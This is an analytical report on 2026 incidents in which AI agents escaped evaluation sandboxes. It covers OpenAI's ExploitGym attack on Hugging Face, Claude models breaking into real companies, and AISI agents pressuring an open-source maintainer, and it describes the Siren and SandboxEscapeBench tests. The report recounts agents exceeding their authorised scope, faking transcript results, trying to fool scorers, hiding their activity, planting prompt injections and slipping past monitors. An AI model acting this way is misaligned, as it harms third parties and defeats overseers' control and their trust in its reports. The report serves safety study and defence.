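Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks therefore came up

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as often as the other 700. This is strong evidence that agents went looking for other methods when they couldn't do what the task required.

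An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be attacked through the intended weakness, which is more than OpenAI's 22%. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so some impossible tasks may have counted as solved.

Impossible tasks can't fully explain what happened, because an agent could also have given up. The prototype was trained to be persistent, and agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of the wrong habits. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website that had no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training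 runs that contributed to the prototype.

Communication between agents probably has a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. The company found rare cases in earlier training where agents without the tool had left notes for one another.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours of starting the new message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read the benchmark's public paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so much of the campaign was an attempt to fool that check. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

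### What the outside reviewers found

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were running the prototype.

OpenAI initially said that its models attacked Hugging Face to get the test solutions. The reviewers concluded that learning how the scorer worked was the more important motive. They looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. When they tried to identify each agent's main motive, it was the scorer for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. They warn that the two motives are often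 hard to separate, so the difference from OpenAI's explanation may be smaller than it looks.

The agents generally understood that the attack went beyond their task. One noted that its user had authorised work on the target program only, and another reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and "peers" were doing it. A few refused to take part. When one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering. But ethical objections seldom changed what the agents did. The reviewers found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

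Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. For example, agents that had nearly used up their allotted computation ran experiments that could ruin their own runs but might reveal something about the scorer. An operator who assumes that each agent will pursue only its own score would not expect this.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had faked results, so the record showed a different command from the one that had run, or output that no command had produced. The reviewers found only small, obvious tests of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the reviewers received, or if the two groups mean different things by "affected". Either way, operators can't fully rely on a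 record produced by software that the agent can reach.

The review has substantial limits, most of which the reviewers acknowledge. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which left out the warnings in May and most of June as well as the later attack on the company's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found errors in its work and thought it sometimes judged the agents too kindly.

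The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but almost all the public evidence on the remedies comes from OpenAI.

### Matching the remedies to the failures

OpenAI made some changes within hours of the discovery and announced others in August. The monitors in the table are systems that examine an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct.

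| What went wrong | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| Agents broke out of their containers | High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines |
| Network controls had a way around them | Two independent layers restrict the network, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster |
| The package service carried messages and gave access to the internet | OpenAI removed it from the research environment and began isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services |
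| Agents with control of a cluster could open new connections | Technical controls are meant to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries |
| No reasoning monitor was running on the evaluation | Monitors must cover all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Staff let a suspicious run continue | Responders should pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and new tools should let them stop whole groups of evaluations |
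| Early observations did not reach the right people | New rules specify when to escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a run |
| Agents would not give up on impossible tasks | Training rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |

The agents escaped through a service that their sandboxes were allowed to contact, so virtual machines alone would not have prevented the attack. A second network layer that allowed the same traffic would not have helped either. Removing the package service was therefore the most direct remedy. But some research still needs material from the internet, and OpenAI lets certain workloads use a cached access service under tighter controls. That service is also shared, so it needs the same scrutiny as the one it partly replaces.

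OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the test favours the monitors, because OpenAI had made them better at recognising this behaviour after studying the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

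In the same August 18 announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The incident was one reason, and another was early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical cyber capabilities.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that some researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

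### The second pause, in September

On September 20, another OpenAI research model reached the internet from a restricted training environment, this time through a gap in the network filtering. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring caught it within 15 minutes. Detection was much faster than in July, when agents had been online for 11 days before the alert that ended the evaluation.

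The automatic shutdown failed, and the model continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI was still developing tools to stop evaluations quickly when it published its technical report in August. The September failure shows why an alarm and a shutdown need separate tests, since a fast alarm does little good if the run continues.

机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, adds that the model's task was to find the author of a blog post. This had nothing to do with hacking, so operators can't reserve strong containment for cyber evaluations. The article also reports that the monitoring system had underrated the seriousness of some earlier attempts, and that one network monitor did not cover this environment. A gap in coverage had also contributed to the July incident.

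OpenAI paused training again. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) tied the pause to the September 20 escape. Condon (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed it was reviewing several summer incidents on US government websites. The company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

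By October 23, OpenAI had rebuilt its containment around offline environments with several layers of isolation and was resuming frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. Those models still found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks.

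## Open connections in Anthropic's and the UK government's tests

In two other cases from the summer of 2026, the connection to the internet was already open, so even a virtual machine that no model could escape would have made no difference. In one case, Anthropic and a testing company both believed the connection was closed, while in the other, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had opened it on purpose.

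### What Anthropic found in its records

On July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, the earliest in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

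All six runs took place in the test environments of Irregular, a company that several AI developers hire to test their models. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machines and find the flag. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but had not told them which systems were off limits. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

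Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total covers every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, and in most of them it presumably had no reason to try, so this rate doesn't measure how often a Claude model attacks strangers when it gets stuck and has a connection.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agents Anthropic used to look through the records overlooked a set of transcripts from machines that had also been online. The company came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and this turned up nothing else as serious.

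### Four models and the signs that their targets were real

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because Irregular's fictional one had almost the same name. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular normally checks for such coincidences and blamed "human oversight". In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble with its intended target, found the real company online and got into the company's systems. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded all the users' email addresses and deleted an account. In every run, it recognised that the company was real but never stopped for that reason, generally assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

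Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It took hundreds of actions trying to open an account there, and even looked for money to buy a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. But one of these systems leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's database.

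Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noted that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The correct date may have looked staged because a model's training data ends well before anyone uses the model.

The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. When its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model looked for it elsewhere. It tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. After scanning roughly 9,000 addresses, it broke into one company's systems, which it thought were part of another contestant's exercise. It later recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

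In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's software. It tried seven more times over the rest of the run. Between attempts, it took over a machine that belonged to someone else and read one person's private information. In its reasoning, it almost always treated the machine as part of the exercise and never raised the question of permission.

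In July, Anthropic pointed out that only the newest of the first three models had stopped by itself, and took this as a cautious sign of progress. Later tests made the stop look more like luck. When researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, up to ten actions at a time, it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. If every ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 130 actions would be

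1 − 0.945¹³ ≈ 0.52,

or about even. But if a model that has once decided to continue tends to keep deciding the same way, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

### How much a false statement explains

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* points out that the environment contradicted what Anthropic had told the model. Being misled in this way partly excuses a model for mistaking a real website for a fake one, and in July Anthropic called the mistake arguably reasonable.

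A small calculation shows how far the excuse goes. Suppose a model starts out 95% sure that it is in a simulation, which is odds of 19 to 1. It then finds something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, such as a genuine security certificate. The odds fall to

19 ÷ 10 = 1.9 to 1,

so the model should still think a simulation more likely, at about 66%. A second independent sign of the same strength brings this down to 16%, and a third to 2%. The false statement can therefore excuse an early mistake, but Mythos 5 kept to its belief for most of a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

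The signs are not really independent, since a perfect copy of the internet would produce all of them. The research model's theory was that it was in such a copy, and no certificate could disprove this. However, building one for a single exercise would be an enormous job, so the theory should have looked very unlikely from the start.

A model can also have good reason to leave a target alone without being sure that the target is real. In one test, researchers interrupted Mythos 5 and asked how likely it was that its target belonged to a real third party, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% and continued.

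### The September assessment

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident to a fresh copy of it, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had reached that conclusion in its reasoning after about 1% of its actions. For the research model, in the period when it was actively investigating, the figures were 66% and 31%. Both models could recognise the evidence but discounted it while they had an exercise to finish.

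The researchers also edited the transcripts at important moments and let the models continue from there. The table gives the share of replays in which the model then acted against outside systems.

| Model | What the researchers added | Without the addition | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | about 45% | 0% |
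| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

The 0% for Mythos 5 makes the model look slightly better than it was, because in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated registry to publish the package on instead. Still, a plain statement worked, unlike the strong hints. With the hints, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but proceeded about as often as before. This is the strongest evidence against the view that a false belief caused the attack, because weakening the belief had so little effect.

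Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so further proof did not change its behaviour, which depended on whether it thought it had permission. When researchers asked, it usually claimed to have permission, but when they asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had.

Anthropic also tried to read the models' internal states and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. The company considers these signs inconclusive because the tools can produce false explanations. Replays are also imperfect, because a replayed model may partly be continuing harmful behaviour from earlier in the transcript, and because the edits and simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce the original environment.

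Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it identified one likely contributor, which was leaving out exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had trained versions of Mythos 5 with and without these exercises. Staff found the version without them more usable, and that version became Mythos 5. The company now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. Many of its training environments are also simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

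METR is to investigate all four incidents independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff. Until it reports, nearly all the evidence about the incidents comes from Anthropic, though much of it is unfavourable to the company.

### The UK institute's test

AISI told its agents nothing false about the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models between July 25 and 28, which compared two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's own systems. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

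In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The difference between the models is large, but 9 runs out of 43 is probably an overestimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such an effort without help.

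In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press a real maintainer to accept the code. It also sent messages and files to people directly, planted prompt injections for other AI systems, and posted offers to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*, the agent chose the project after searching for keywords from the exercise and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise.

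The agents were in separate virtual machines, but they could leave each other messages on a public website, just as OpenAI's agents could through a package service. None of them tried to break out of its virtual machine, and they had little need to because they already had internet access.

People prevented most of the harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, so the agent briefly gained access to only that environment. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on someone being vigilant.

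### Operational failure or misbehaviour

AISI gives evidence for both readings. A mistake in some of its prompts led agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. Nobody was watching the runs live. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets.

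*Deviant Machines* (2026) stresses AISI's finding that the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. Nobody had asked the agents to deceive anyone. The word "unprompted" in the title of Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* fits the deception but not the hacking, which was the agents' task. AISI can't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

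The UK case also limits how reassuring Anthropic's assessment can be. Anthropic found that Claude did not hide its actions or work with other agents in any of its four incidents. Mythos 5 did both in AISI's test, which the assessment did not cover.

Much of the evidence for an operational failure is that so many different models behaved similarly. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Willison quotes a report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, stopping each time once it identified them as real. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reported that in Meta's case, too, a testing partner's error had put the model online. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment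 and monitoring as well as the misconfiguration.

Models differ a great deal under the same conditions. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 31% and 33%, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also stated that its surroundings were in some way fake, which was true in this exercise.

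Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, reached a conclusion closer to the operational reading. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, mostly ordinary accidents and attacks on agents, and ran five models through them. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. However, they did not test Mythos 5, and three of the incidents they could not reproduce were containment failures in evaluations, where the rebuilt tasks gave the models no reason to attack an outside machine.

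The two readings are mostly compatible. The open connection made the attacks possible in every case, and a broken or impossible task made them likely. How far a model then went depended largely on its training. The connection is the easiest of these for an operator to fix before the next run, but an operator who fixes only that is relying on never making the same kind of mistake again.

### Rules for evaluation partners

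Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of rules.

By default, an evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the service that runs the model. The tester should verify this before every evaluation, and the check has to cover more than the agent's own machine, because the research model got online through the machines it was supposed to attack. Before the tests begin, the model should also spend time trying to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

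Testers should confirm that each challenge is solvable. This check would have helped in some of AISI's runs, and the institute has adopted it. It wouldn't have been enough for the research model or the early Opus 4.6, because their targets disappeared partway through. A model therefore also needs a way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

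Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim is false, the model could explain the contradiction by concluding that everything it can reach is fake. An instruction still applies when the network is misconfigured, so a model that finds a connection has still been told not to use it.

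Instructions are a fairly weak barrier, though. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time, but this fell to 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Wang and colleagues found that repeating a rule in the user's message left the harm rate at 67 to 80% in the incidents their models repeated most. A warning after every tool result worked better if it named both the hazard and its consequence, and cut harm to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests repeating the limits throughout a run, close to the actions they concern.

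Finally, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if the model leaves the permitted scope. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so even a slow monitor would have had time to intervene. The company now uses a classifier that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access before they take effect, and says that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents.

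Showing a monitor the model's reasoning can greatly change what it flags. An older monitor, which reviewed transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The effect was the opposite for the research model. The monitor caught the incident only because the model eventually wrote that it had harmed a real company, and it flagged nothing when it saw only the actions. A tester could run two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, and stop the run if either flags a problem.

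Some tests will still need the internet. According to CyberScoop, Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may underestimate what attackers could do with a model. Anthropic will consider exceptions if it can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its scope. AISI now requires a reason for each grant of access and is adding finer network controls. An allowlist of websites would be too coarse, as it was for Cowork. AISI's agents made their most serious attempt through GitHub, which a tester might well want to allow so that agents can download tools.

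## Tests of whether agents can leave a sandbox and whether they do

An agent escapes only if it can get out and tries to. Researchers measure ability by telling a model to escape and recording whether it succeeds. They measure inclination by giving it ordinary work in a sandbox that has a gap, without mentioning escape. The results can differ widely, since a highly skilled model may never try to leave and a weaker one may try often and fail.

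### A container inside a virtual machine

Testing whether a model can escape a sandbox is risky, because a model that succeeds ends up on the machine that runs the test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a test environment has to be more secure than the target inside it, because otherwise an agent may find it easier to break the environment than to do the task. It adds that most benchmarks rely almost entirely on the agent's good behaviour to prevent this.

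*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that appeared in March and puts one sandbox inside another. The model runs commands in a container, which runs in a virtual machine. The flag is a file in the virtual machine, outside the container. A model that reads the flag has escaped from the container, but the hypervisor still separates the model from the researchers' computer, where the program that controls the test runs.

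The benchmark has 18 tasks. In each one, the researchers added a known weakness to the inner sandbox, while the outer layer has none that they know of. They tell the model that it is in a container and that its job is to get out, but it has to find the weakness itself. Crashing the sandbox counts as a failure, because in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the agent.

The first models tested escaped in many of the easier tasks but none of the hardest. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, escaped at least once in every task, so the public benchmark can no longer measure whether the strongest models are improving. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the institute also keeps a private set of tests.

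These results don't measure how likely a model is to escape from a well-run system, because every task contained a weakness, nobody was watching for intruders, and escapes from the virtual machine were out of scope. The scores also depend partly on whether a model is willing to try. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest it may have lost skill during training. But GPT-5.2 stopped trying early in 92% of its failed attempts and often questioned whether it was authorised, so reluctance may explain some of the difference.

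In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos Preview had left a restricted environment when instructed to try. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* reports that the model then went beyond its instructions by posting details on public websites.

### How Siren tempts an agent

Few agents outside a laboratory are ever instructed to escape. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, November 2026) describes a test of what Claude models do without that instruction. Anthropic now runs the test on new models before deployment.

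Each Siren scenario gives the model a routine software or operations task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something helpful just outside, such as a file, a login or a simulated internet service. In our repair job, the agent would be unable to download a package, but could use a fault in the sandbox to reach a login that would let it do so. The prompt never includes permission to leave the sandbox, but it may include what Anthropic calls tempters, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure.

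The 26 sandboxes include containers, gVisor and virtual machines. As in SandboxEscapeBench, they all run inside a second, hardened sandbox. Anthropic combined the 26 sandboxes with different tasks, baits and prompts to make more than 1,700 scenarios, which it fixed so that all models could be tested on the same ones. It tested six models without the safeguards in its products: Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

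Siren has two main measures. Reaching outside means accessing something beyond the sandbox, or trying to. Misaligned use means using what is there in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. An agent that opens a folder outside the sandbox, realises where it is and tells the user has reached outside without misusing anything. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade-news report, describes a category between the two, in which the model uses outside material, whether or not it had a good reason.

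### Results by model

Mythos 5.2 and the three 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios but went on to misaligned use in only 0.6% to 1.6%, or at most about one in thirteen of the scenarios in which they reached outside. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports misaligned use in 12.7% of scenarios for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Out of 1,700 scenarios, misaligned use occurred in about 440 for Mythos 5 and in 10 to 27 for each of the 5.2 and 5.5 models.

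Another Anthropic test, with more than 1,800 scenarios, showed a similar difference. Mythos 5 used material from outside its sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so in just over 3% and Sonnet 5.5 in about 5%.

Anthropic isn't certain why the newer models do better. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes a WIRED interview in which O'Rahilly says the company has added training on respecting boundaries and this could be a main cause. He also thinks smarter models may do better because they reason about whether to give in.

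Models reached outside more often mainly because of how the instructions were worded. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Some prompts told the model that it had wide powers over the machine, or asked for a thorough search and an account of everywhere it had looked. Without that text, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

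This makes some attempts to reach outside the sandbox look less like defiance. An agent told to search thoroughly may reasonably think the next folder is part of the search, and many operators write such instructions without thinking about the sandbox. It also makes the second measure, misaligned use, more important, because that measure excludes anything a reasonable reading of the task would cover. The measure still depends on someone's judgment of what is reasonable, which in Siren was Anthropic's.

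### Stating the rules, reporting gaps and checking actions

The simplest remedy was to tell the model what kind of sandbox it was in and give it six rules about the boundary, including "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". This made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. For the four newer models, the rate fell to about 2% or less, according to 杨. A fall from 21% to 2% is a reduction of about 90%, so the 68% must belong to one of the older models, which means the rules apparently helped least with the kind of model that most needed them.

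Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting faults in the sandbox, and the rate at which they reached outside the sandbox fell by 7 to 33 percentage points. Without such a tool, a model that finds a gap may think it must either use the gap or abandon the task. After a report, the operator can also repair the gap before another agent finds it.

The third measure was auto mode, the classifier in Claude Code that checks actions before they run. Anthropic took cases of misaligned use from its records and replayed the commands to the classifier. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, reports that it blocked the first command that read or fetched the restricted material in 96% to 100% of these cases. That is much better than the 83% block rate for overeager actions that Anthropic had reported for such a classifier in May. But the company used Siren to tune auto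 mode as well as to test it, which probably inflates the newer figure. A replay also can't show what an agent would do after a block, such as look for another route.

With all three measures in place, the models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1%, or about two scenarios, in Mythos 5.

Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't support this conclusion, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and didn't compare the rules with a sound one. Anthropic says that the measures don't replace configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

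A written rule also works only while the model takes account of it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. The agent began deleting emails anyway, apparently because it lost her instruction when it condensed a very large inbox to fit its working memory, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Software that stored the rule separately and checked each deletion against it would not have had this problem.

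### How far the rates apply to ordinary work

Every Siren scenario has a gap and a bait, so the results show how often a model reaches outside when both are present. Most real sandboxes presumably have neither at a given moment. Suppose that one task in a thousand offers both, and that agents behave as the newer models did in Siren, reaching outside a quarter of the time and misusing something 1% of the time. They would then reach outside in

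0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025

of all tasks, or one in 4,000, and misuse something in one in 100,000. An operator who runs a million tasks a day would still have ten cases of misuse a day. Nobody knows the real figure for gaps, and it could differ greatly between a careful operator and a careless one. Real tasks may also be less tempting.

The behaviour also occurs in normal operation, outside staged tests. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandboxes that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to train agents, reports that agents searched the platform's files and communication channels for leftover answers. After DeepSeek restricted access to these, one agent's attempt to get around the restriction damaged the file system and forced it to shut down.

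Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models for similar cases and found no model that had broken through the boundary of its standard sandbox to reach outside resources. Models had used gaps left by mistaken settings, but this did not compromise any outside systems. That fits the pattern in Siren, in which models often use an existing gap but seldom do anything serious with it.

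Another limitation is that Anthropic is testing its own models. It wrote the scenarios, decided what counted as misuse, and trained the newer models to respect boundaries before measuring whether they did. If the training resembled the test, the models may have learned to handle this kind of scenario without becoming more careful in others. Siren's published results cover only Claude models, so they don't show how Claude compares with other developers' models.

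Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's in cyber evaluations, because it had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Siren partly fills this gap, but it too covers only situations its designers thought of.

SmarterArticles describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. That is close to the lower end of Siren's rates for reaching outside the sandbox, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because exceeding a user's authority is a broader category that need not involve a sandbox.

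### What a sandboxed agent can learn about its surroundings

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Chalmers wanted to keep clues out of his virtual worlds for a similar reason, and AISI has since tried to keep them out of a real sandbox.

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Staff put the agent in a sandbox on their research platform, blocked outside network access except to language models, and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. The agent used small traces in its settings and connections to identify AISI, work out an employee's full name and describe part of the institute's cloud systems. It also found a list of over a thousand customised models and used their names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of AISI's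 research.

After each round, staff removed or hid some of the clues, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. It also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. The agent had been instructed to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can learn but gives little evidence of how often one would look without being told to. A model can also suspect a test without identifying the laboratory. AISI warns that removing every detail may not help, because an unusually empty environment is itself a clue.

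A model that knows it is being tested could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of ability like SandboxEscapeBench, it would look less capable of escaping than it is. If the test instead measures whether the model chooses to escape, it could stay inside even if it would leave when not being tested.

### How recognition changes behaviour

Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran audits, separate from Siren, and used tools that read the model's internal states to look for signs that it had treated an audit as a test and let this influence a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, and objects that the company does little to estimate whether this awareness made the model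 behave better or worse, or by how much.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one case. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with more safeguards. In a scenario designed to tempt it into cheating, it took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the same sentence made little difference, with 57% falling to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system, despite seldom cheating in most of the tempting scenarios. peralice calls the work very tentative.

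These results could mean that Siren makes the newest models look too good. If recognising the test had lowered their misaligned use by the same factor as in peralice's scenario, the highest rate of 1.6% would otherwise have been

1.6% × 34 ÷ 7 ≈ 7.8%.

That would be a much worse result, but still less than a third of Mythos 5's rate. On this rough assumption, recognition could explain part of the improvement but probably not all.

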